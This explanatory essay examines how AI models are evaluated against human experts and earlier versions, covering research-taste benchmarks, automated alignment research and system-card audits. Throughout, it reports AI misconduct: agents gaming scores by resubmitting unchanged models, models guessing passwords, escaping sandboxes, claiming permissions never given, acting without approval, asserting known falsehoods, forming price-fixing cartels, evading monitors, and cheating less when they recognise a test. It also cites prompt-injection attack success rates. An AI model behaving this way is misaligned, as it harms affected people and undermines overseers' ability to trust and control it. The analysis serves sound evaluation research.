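Comparing a student with a specialist model shows how much of the specialist's skill the student has picked up, but not whether either is good enough for a hospital or a research group to rely on. To judge that, developers use qualified people as the standard, in one of three ways. They can treat experts' answers as the correct labels, so that success means agreeing with them. They can treat experts' performance as the score to beat, with an outside check to decide who was right. Or they can treat experts' ordinary conduct as the norm, so that a model succeeds if it behaves about as they do.

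Suppose a model decides which of 100 patients need urgent treatment, and follow-up examinations later show which of them did. The model judges 95 patients correctly and the hospital's doctors judge 80 correctly, so the model clearly succeeds if the goal is to beat the doctors. But the result changes if the developers never see the follow-up results and use the doctors' decisions as labels. If the model's errors are independent of the doctors', the two agree on about 77 patients, 76 where both are right and one where both are wrong. The model then scores about 77, while a model that copied every decision, including the mistakes, would score 100.

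When experts' conduct is the standard, a model can meet it by repeating their mistakes. For example, some patients with a cold insist on an antibiotic that won't help them. If doctors give in 30% of the time and the model does too, the model meets the standard, even though the right rate is close to zero.

### Experts' answers as labels

When experts are right with probability $q$, a model is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

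$$mq + (1-m)(1-q).$$

If a fraction $q$ of the experts' labels are correct, a model that always answers correctly scores only $q$ when graded against them. To score higher, a model has to predict the experts' mistakes, and training on their labels rewards it for doing so.

Researchers accept this cap when they have no outside check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety graded them from 1 to 5. Four of them graded each question's proposals, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark keeps proposal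 pairs that one rater graded at least two points apart with strong confidence in both grades, and that rater's preference counts as the correct answer.

Before discussion, raters agreed with each other 53 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance, so their first impressions would have been nearly useless as labels. After discussion, raters who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with a strongly confident colleague 68 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent when the grades were also two points apart. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues estimate agreement at 77 per cent by drawing a grade for each proposal from these other raters and checking which proposal has the higher grade. A more direct measure, which uses only people who graded both proposals, gives 83 per cent but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

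The paper calls the 77 per cent agreement rate "expert performance", which makes it easy to mistake for the highest possible score. If one proposal in every pair is truly better, 77 per cent agreement could mean that the labels are right 95 per cent of the time and the other raters 80 per cent, in which case a perfect judge would score 95 per cent. It could also mean that both are right about 87 per cent of the time, in which case a perfect judge would score about 87 per cent. A model that scored 90 per cent might therefore have better judgement than the experts, or it might just be good at guessing what a particular rater likes.

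No model has come close enough for this to matter. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 per cent, and the lowest score was about 41. With so few pairs, any score within about ten points of 50 could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Models fail partly because they tend to reward proposals that answer the original question well, even though the rubric tells them and the human raters not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. This implies that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals came from the same question, far fewer than it would have by guessing. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Someone who had asked the question because they needed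 an answer might well agree with the models.

The raters' recorded discussions show how far the labels depend on matters of fact. In 17 per cent of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent someone didn't know of relevant earlier work, both of which discussion can fix. In another 23 per cent, the raters had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment might one day settle these. But in 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and it is hard to see what a correct label would be in those cases.

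In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objects that both the human raters and the model, Fable 5, were too constrained. The raters had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. In other comments, readers ask what would happen if models could debate each other too. More time might well raise agreement between experts, which would improve the labels and make the human figure harder for models to match.

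Later results can sometimes replace experts as the standard. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) searches records of AI agents working on long tasks for points where two runs differ only in the direction the agent chose. The direction with the better outcome becomes the correct answer, so expert opinion doesn't limit the score. However, the method requires someone to have followed both directions far enough to see where they led, and for most research proposals no one has.

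### Thirty human ideas and 150 machine attempts

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* treats experts' performance as the score to beat. The August 2026 study covers ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a refusal), prompt injection (instructions hidden in documents or tool output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received the model's scores on the failure's benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Monitors rejected methods that copied a stronger model or used benchmark data, and methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

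The human experts were 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop each one. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea, but the idea itself had to be their own. The organisers then implemented every idea, trained the model with it three times and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods.

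On all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more of the distance to a perfect score than the best human idea did, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On three of the failures they had little to beat, because no human idea scored above zero without harming general abilities. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours.

The study states that this is not a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents could drop what failed and build on what worked. The five agents produced about 150 methods in 48 hours, so at an even pace they would have made about 20 scored attempts in the first 6.4 hours. An experienced researcher with 20 scored attempts would presumably also improve on the first one.

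Picking the best of 150 methods also inflates the agents' score. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a standard error of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. With four ideas, roughly the number people supplied per failure, it would be about three points too high. Some agents deliberately exploited this noise. The study flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged models that an agent had resubmitted in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. The study excluded them. The agents' methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, so luck can't explain the whole improvement over the untrained models, but it may explain some of the lead over people.

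Whether a summary reports the average or the best human result matters just as much. In Anthropic's example of deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 per cent. Anthropic later reports in the same summary that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent ahead of the best human idea. This implies that the best human idea closed about two thirds of the gap, so most of the difference between 85 and 20 comes from averaging one good human idea with several weak ones.

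The study concludes that people should build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find. The costs support this division. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the organisers paid researchers $150 an hour, so five agents surpass the best human idea for about $130 plus computing. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction, though all of them began by reading the same published research, most of it presumably written by people.

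A second experiment comes closer to testing agents against experts with time, money and a reason to do well. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score in automated audits of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with the company's full training, closed 72 per cent. The agent used only about 2,400 examples, but it fell short even though it optimised for these very audits, while Anthropic's staff had to produce a model that was safe and useful in general.

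### The best expert under equal conditions

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, remove several of these imbalances. They wrote eight research problems on topics such as selecting pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts. A person or a model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and a separate agent writes the code in either case. Each person or model gets 40 hours of computing on one GPU within a total of 120 hours. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand, and none could use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two people attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the score to beat.

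The main measure compares how much computing a model and the best expert need to reach the same result. If the expert used 40 GPU hours to reach a score that a model reached with 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 came second at about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, which is parity with the expert.

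This comparison favours people, because Jaffe and Sherburn set the best human attempt against the model's average over six runs. That makes the result stronger evidence than the agents' victory in August. Both sides had equal computing, but an expert's run cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. With the same money, the model could have thought for longer or tried several times.

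Other features of the test favor models. Every problem comes with a fast, reliable score, which researchers seldom have in real work. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. The experts were never tested this way, so the 0.54 compares a model without scores to people who had them. Judging by the transcripts, the experts might have coped better. The strongest of the experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

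Opus 5 roughly equals the best expert at running experiments, but it was among the models that scored near chance on *TASTE*, which tests whether a model can predict which of two proposals an expert will prefer. It may be a poor judge of proposals, since steering experiments with quick feedback is a different skill. Or experts' preferences between short proposals may be a poor guide to what works. Testing this would require carrying out the proposals and comparing the results.

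*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) offers some support for the idea that designing studies and choosing questions are separate skills. It uses the published work of one leading political scientist as the benchmark. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. One distinguished career is a demanding standard, but we can infer little from it about how the models would compare with the rest of the profession.

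### Ordinary conduct as the norm

Nobody can say exactly how often a good adviser should take the user's side, so people's answers are a natural comparison. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 models with people on requests for advice and on Reddit posts whose writers were clearly in the wrong. On average, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. When given each side of the same conflict in turn, the models told both parties that they were not at fault in 48 per cent of cases. The human answers are useful here because they show that advice doesn't have to be this flattering.

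Human experts are less useful as a goal. People flatter each other too, and they discriminate. In a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers made-up CVs that differed in the applicant's name. Applicants with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more calls for interview than those with Black-sounding names. A recruitment model that matched the employers' conduct would pass a test of human likeness and reproduce the discrimination.

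The reference point affects how much progress a drop in sycophancy represents. Suppose people give in to a mistaken user 30 times in 100 and a model does so 60 times. Training that lowers the model's rate to 30 closes the entire gap to human conduct but only half the gap to zero. If further training lowers it to 10, the model has closed five sixths of the original gap to zero but is now 20 points below the human rate. The August study measures sycophancy against a perfect score, so it would count that last step as progress.

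The objection is decisive where everyone can agree on the right answer, such as whether to give up a plain fact under pressure or judge an applicant by name. In those cases, matching people is at best a minimum. The objection is much weaker where both too much and too little of something are faults. An adviser who never offers sympathy to a grieving user isn't an improvement on one who offers it as often as a kind person would, and there is no perfect score to aim for. Even then, developers have to choose which people to copy. Strangers on an internet forum are probably blunter than friends, and a therapist would respond differently from both. Arguably, a model should be held to a higher standard than any of them, because one model gives the same bad advice to millions of people, whereas human advisers make different mistakes.

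*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models research literature that ends in 2025, asks them for research proposals, and scores the proposals by how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the six models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue.

By this measure, a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a failure. *IdeaTaste* checked for this by having experts review proposals without knowing their source, and the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. So current models' unusual ideas are probably mostly weak. But the check is not fully independent, because the reviewers belong to the same research culture as the papers and may undervalue the same things. A few of the unusual ideas could also be excellent despite the low average,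 and a few can be enough in research.

Keeping a model close to human conduct can protect against strange behaviour, but if training measures success by similarity to human conduct, a model with ordinary human failings gets full marks.

### What makes an expert baseline sound

A claim that a model is "better than experts" means little until readers know which experts and under what conditions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for tests of whether models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities, after consulting 23 specialists. For a human baseline, it asks developers to report:

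- who took part and how the developers recruited them;
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's;
- how the developers got them to perform at their best.

Under the standard, developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. If people grade the answers, developers should also report how far the graders agree. Readers need that figure when experts' judgements are the labels. McCaslin and colleagues note that some reports call a model "above human average" without defining the level of expertise behind that average.

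The standard covers reporting but not quality, so a company could meet it by disclosing fully and honestly that it used five unmotivated students. But the same questions show where the three main studies differ.

| Study | Experts | Conditions for people | Human figure | AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* | 28, for seven failures | Up to eight hours, no feedback | Best idea for each failure | Best of about 150 methods |
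| Jaffe and Sherburn | 24, at least two per problem | Same computing and time limits as models | Best attempt on each problem | Average of six runs |
| Baig and colleagues | 10, four per question | About ten minutes per proposal, with discussion | Agreement with other experts | Average over both orders of the pair |

Recruiting more experts makes their average score more precise without systematically raising or lowering it, but it tends to raise their best score. If experts' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of three will typically score about 68 and the best of ten about 75. A model that scores 70 would then beat the average expert and a typical best of three, but lose to a typical best of ten. *TasteVal* had an average of three experts per problem, so with a larger group the best human score would probably have been higher, and Opus 5.5's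 lead might have been smaller.

Whether to compare a model with the average expert or the best one depends on the purpose. A clinic deciding whether to use a model instead of whichever doctor is on duty should compare it with the average doctor, while a laboratory that can give a problem to its strongest researcher should compare it with that researcher. For dangerous abilities, the best expert may be the wrong comparison. A model can be less capable than a leading virologist and still greatly help someone with ill intentions and little training, so comparing it with the virologist would make it look safer than it is.

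Years of experience are a rough guide to expertise. The August study required at least one year in AI safety and a relevant paper, but acknowledges that researchers at leading companies may have stronger incentives, more resources and more time. *TASTE* recruited experienced researchers, but they sometimes graded proposals outside their specialism, and their self-reported confidence only partly corrects for that.

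Time and tools are hard to equalise between human experts and models. Eight hours is plenty of time to write down an idea but very little to develop a training method. *TasteVal* barred experts from using AI to design experiments, which is sensible if the aim is to measure human ability. But for a company deciding whether to hand a project over to a model, the realistic alternative is an expert who uses AI.

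### Baselines that models have outgrown

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that players work out by exploring, shows how quickly a human baseline can stop distinguishing people from models. Every frontier model scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark appeared, according to R&D World. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9 per cent with an OpenAI adapter that kept the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed. The benchmark's makers had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* concludes that Astra has surpassed people on that measure.

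The adapter is specific to one company, which is a reason to leave it out when ranking models. But including it arguably makes conditions more equal when comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. With the adapter, the median player is now too low a standard for the best models, and comparing them with the most efficient players would be more informative.

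OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) graded answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. It also had physicians write answers, some from scratch and some starting from a model's answers. Physicians improved on the answers of models from around September 2024, but about seven months later, they no longer improved on average on the answers of the April 2025 models. Physicians who wrote without help scored lower than the models. However, writing long replies to chat messages isn't a normal part of a doctor's job, and a low score for it doesn't mean that the doctor would treat patients badly.

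Physicians' answers have therefore lost most of their value as a score to beat on this benchmark, but the benchmark still depends on physicians because they wrote the criteria. These criteria can still work when models far outperform physicians, since people can recognise good answers that they would not have written. They fail when a correct answer contradicts them because it relies on something the physicians did not know. The answer then loses marks, and the score alone does not distinguish it from a mistake.

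## Earlier versions of a model as the standard

Much of the published safety evidence for a new model compares it with the developer's earlier models. Staff run the same tests on the new model and one or more predecessors, and report each difference as an improvement or a regression. The results appear in a system card, a long report published with the model. This method doesn't require recruiting outside experts for comparison or agreeing on how a perfect model would behave.

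### How Anthropic's audit compares versions

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos has looser restrictions in fields such as biology and is open only to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Mythos 5.1 shows slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Claude Opus 5, but less than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

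"Misaligned behaviour" is a catch-all score for both helping users with harmful plans and taking undesirable actions unprompted. An automated audit produces it in four steps:

1. Anthropic draws up about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. They include attempts at misuse, opportunities to misbehave and routine work.
2. An investigator model acts out each scenario with the model under test. It can write the instructions, play the user, invent the results of tools, provide an isolated computer (a sandbox), or rewind and try something else.
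3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, with a maximum of 10.
4. Anthropic averages each dimension over about 4,100 sessions per model.

The judge scores every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. Most scores are therefore very low, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. If a behaviour can arise in only 50 of the 4,100 sessions, a model that scored 10 in all 50 and 1 everywhere else would average 1.11.

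Anthropic presents the overall scores in charts and describes the differences in words. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, reports a score of about 1.4 for that model's misaligned behaviour, the best result in its comparison. An average of 1.4 could mean that about 4 per cent of sessions scored 10 and the rest 1, which would be far more worrying than if 40 per cent scored 2 and the rest 1.

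The verdict on Mythos 5.1 depends on which earlier model the reader compares it with. The last row of the table comes from a separate honesty test.

| Behaviour of Mythos 5.1 | Compared with Mythos 5 | Compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour overall | Better | Slightly worse |
| Accepting claims of permission it cannot check | About the same | Worse |
| Trying to reach outside its sandbox | Better | About the same |
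| Acting without required human approval | Better | Slightly worse |
| Ignoring explicit constraints | Better | Better |
| Claiming that unfinished work is complete | Better | Better |
| Asserting known falsehoods under pressure | Worse | Worse |

A customer replacing Mythos 5 needs to know how Mythos 5.1 compares with it, and one choosing between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 needs the comparison with Opus 5. Anthropic had described Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the audit, so the second comparison is also with the previous best. A company could make a new model look better by picking a weaker predecessor, just as it could raise a win rate by picking a weaker opponent. Anthropic avoids this by reporting both comparisons.

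Requiring a new model to match the best of its predecessors on each dimension would be too strict. If a new model and three predecessors were equally good and only chance separated their scores, the new model would still score below at least one predecessor on about three quarters of the dimensions.

### Why developers use the method

Comparing versions removes many errors that would make a single score hard to trust. A harsh judge is harsh to both models, and an unrealistic scenario is unrealistic for both. Running the same scenarios on both models also makes the comparison more precise. If each average has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.028. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the same scenarios tend to push both scores up or down, this falls to 0.013. (The investigator adapts to each model's replies, so the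 real correlation may be lower.)

Comparing a model with an earlier version only works if the developer runs the old model again under the same conditions. Gray Swan, a company that tests Anthropic's models against attacks, found that some runs in earlier system cards were labelled as being without extended reasoning when the models had used it. Anyone who copied those figures from an old card would have compared two different set-ups.

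The method is also good at catching regressions. In the MASK honesty test, a user or a developer's instructions press the model to contradict something it believes. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of the system card, reports honesty rates of 85 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 91 for Mythos 5 and 95 for Opus 5. The 85 per cent rate is hard to judge on its own, but Anthropic could see from the drop that something had changed, and its staff traced this to instructions to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked. Mythos 5.1 recognised that such claims were false but went along with them more often when it considered them harmless.

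### OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol

Two days after Anthropic published its card, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and described it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a new suite of alignment tests, Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised tasks. Astra was also less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and office settings. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

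The Codex simulation is probably the most useful of these results, because it gives both models a large amount of the kind of work OpenAI's staff assign. However, OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor flags 80 cases, while Astra gets 40 flags. If the monitor flags 80 per cent of Astra's cases too, Astra misbehaved 50 times, half as often as Sol. If it flags 50 per cent, Astra misbehaved 80 times, a fifth less often than Sol.

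The LessWrong review calls this side of Astra "really scary", though it credits OpenAI with taking the problem seriously. OpenAI answers that the monitoring results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is a reasonable reply for ordinary work, where nobody gives such an instruction. It would be more convincing with an estimate of how much the monitor misses for each model, which people could make by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

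### A lower rate with more incidents

Even if Astra really misbehaves half as often per task, the number of incidents may still grow. Suppose an old model does something seriously wrong in 2 of every 100,000 tasks and handles 10 million tasks a month, so it causes 200 incidents a month. Its successor halves the rate to 1 in 100,000 but handles 100 million tasks a month, so it causes 1,000 incidents, five times as many. If people also trust the new model with more important work, so that the average incident does twice the damage, total harm is ten times as high.

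Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than its earlier models but posed a higher risk. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of that model's system card, quotes Anthropic as calling it the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin". In the same card, Anthropic wrote that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released so far. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly, even if it does so less often. In a separate risk report, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

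Comparing rates is still right when two models would do the same work. In the example above, the successor causes 100 incidents on the original 10 million tasks, where the old model would have caused 200. The other 900 come from the 90 million additional tasks. Withholding the new model would prevent those 900 only if nobody gave the extra tasks to the old model instead. Deciding whether the total risk is acceptable therefore requires a forecast of how people will use the model, which no audit of its behaviour can provide.

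For some failures, improving on the predecessor may not be enough, because even a very low rate may be too high. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model working around safety checks, sometimes by claiming permission that the user had never given. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and Anthropic believes that Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions less often than Mythos 5 did, but that rate could still mean almost 100 cases in a million completions. The LessWrong review separates understandable failures, which nobody should expect to eliminate, from those where every instance is a problem, and places the invented permissions in the second group.

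In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an earlier system card, Mowshowitz argues that alignment is improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk keeps rising. On this view, the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety.

### Small losses that add up

A rule that compares each release only with the previous one can allow a large decline in small steps. If the rule allows misconduct to rise by 2 per cent per release, ten releases can all pass and still leave misconduct 22 per cent higher, since $1.02^{10} \approx 1.22$. The arithmetic is similar when developers reset the anchor during training and measure each round's movement only from the latest copy.

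The result also depends on whether the 2 per cent limit applies to dishonesty or honesty. Suppose a model is honest in 95 per cent of test cases and dishonest in 5 per cent. If dishonesty can rise by 2 per cent of its current value at each release, it can reach 6.1 per cent after ten releases. If honesty can fall by 2 per cent of its current value at each release, it can drop to 77.6 per cent over the same period, leaving dishonesty at 22.4 per cent, more than four times its original level.

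Developers who set no tolerance may still have one in practice, because tests can't detect small changes. The version of MASK that Anthropic uses has 904 prompts. At scores near 90 per cent, a difference between two models has to be almost three points before it is unlikely to be due to chance, assuming their errors are independent. A developer that reacted only to clear drops could let the score fall by 2.5 points at each release, from 95 per cent to 70 after ten releases. Anthropic published system cards for at least six new models between June and November 2026, so ten releases can take less than a year.

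There is no proof of such a slide in Anthropic's models, but two cards from September 2026 report declines in the same areas. According to the LessWrong review, the share of safe responses in longer conversations fell from 96 per cent for Fable 5 to 73 per cent for Fable 5.1 on tracking and surveillance, and from 79 to 65 per cent on influence operations. Unsafe responses about surveillance became nearly seven times as common. Anthropic's summary nevertheless describes Fable 5.1 as about as good as Mythos 5 in longer conversations, with some differences. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported regressions on both topics compared with Opus 5. The two models belong to separate lines with separate predecessors, so a reader has to compare the cards to notice the pattern.

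Verbal ratings can drift in the same way. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. By September, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.1 "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic attributes this change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to a comparison between versions.

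Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about how Anthropic assesses dangerous biological abilities. Each new model is a modest improvement on the last, and Mowshowitz doubts that the method will identify the one that crosses an important threshold in advance: "The frog continues to boil." Mowshowitz nevertheless agrees with Anthropic's decision on biology for version 5.2 and tentatively agrees that its misalignment risk is still low.

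Developers could reduce drift by also comparing each release with a fixed older model, perhaps one from a year earlier, and by setting some limits that don't depend on any predecessor. Comparison with a fixed model shows the total change since that model. It becomes less informative as newer models do work that the old one could not, so it can't replace comparison with the previous release.

### Faults that both versions share

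Comparing a model with an earlier version won't reveal a fault that both have to the same degree. Anthropic found an extreme case in tasks where a model operates a computer through its screen. When the task began at a login page and the prompt contained no password, every current Claude model tried to guess the credentials in every run, so a comparison of versions would have shown no regression.

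Anthropic discovered the behaviour by monitoring Mythos 5.1's training. Some training tasks had started at a login page without supplying a password, so a model that guessed one earned a reward. A wider check found that around half of the computer-use training environments encouraged such shortcuts or made them possible, and Anthropic has removed these environments from future runs until it can improve them. It had tested new environments before using them, but with older, less capable models that could not find all the loopholes, so flawed environments got into training. It had also not rechecked old environments after its testing improved.

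An outside partner found another shared fault. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a weakness in the partner's sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity because the model didn't hide what it did and changed nothing outside the test. Both versions broke the simple rule that models must stay inside the sandbox, but comparing them with each other would show no difference.

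A predecessor can also be a low standard. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had internet access and none of the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic has since added sandbox-escape scenarios to its audit, and Mythos 5.1 does better on them than Mythos 5. The improvement is welcome, but given how Mythos 5 behaved, it is weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is safe enough.

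Developers also do not always know the faults of earlier models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. One happened in January 2026 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not find it until August, so the model's record had looked cleaner than it was. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Undiscovered faults matter for more than one comparison, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones.

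### When a different test changes the verdict

Which version looks better can depend on the test. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported about the same level of misaligned behaviour as in Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses, got a less favourable result. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to this, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the result is a warning rather than a firm finding.

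Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection in coding tasks give a clearer example. The company used two automated attackers, the second trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against models that could use extended reasoning but had no special protection against injection.

| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
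| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |

With the older attacker, Fable 5.1 is a clear regression from Opus 5. With the newer one, it is a large improvement.

Part of the reason is that Fable 5.1 passes a request to a predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a safety filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk. In the older test, Opus 4.8 gave 95 per cent of Fable 5.1's valid responses and 99 per cent of Fable 5's, so the nearly equal scores of 9.3 and 9.7 per cent mostly compare Opus 4.8 with itself. No attack succeeded in either test when Fable 5.1 answered directly. Since users get the combined result, the comparison is a fair measure of the product, but it reveals little about Fable 5.1 itself.

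Tests that developers build from a predecessor's failures tend to favour its successor. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 20 of 1,000 situations, and their failures are unrelated. If the developers turn the old model's 20 failures into a test, the old model will score 0 per cent and the new one about 98 per cent, although they are equally reliable. Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks from public competitions has this problem, since people tailor their attacks to the models in the competition. Anthropic therefore reports results on it only for models that were not targets.

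### When the fault raises the score

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a fault can help a new version win the comparison. The update made GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had done well in its usual offline tests. The company had also run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the test results were favourable.

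Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Many people enjoy agreement and praise, so the A/B test probably favoured much the same behaviour as the new reward and could not serve as an independent check on it. A comparison with the previous version would still have caught the problem if one of the tests had measured sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

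### Tests that the newer model recognises

Comparing two versions of a model assumes that a test affects both in the same way. This assumption fails if only one of them behaves differently when it recognises a test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, seem to recognise tests more often than their predecessors. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the new system card, for which Anthropic examined the models' internal activity during audit sessions. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a choice in 43 per cent of sessions, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

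A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
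| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The new version improves by 23 percentage points in one column and 46 in the other. A developer whose tests are easy to recognise would report something like the larger figure, while users, whose tasks are not tests, might get the smaller one. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days on a single, very artificial task and calls the findings tentative. In a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. However, peralice thinks the two models lie and exaggerate about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 has mainly become better at avoiding obvious traps.

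### Predecessors as judges and teachers

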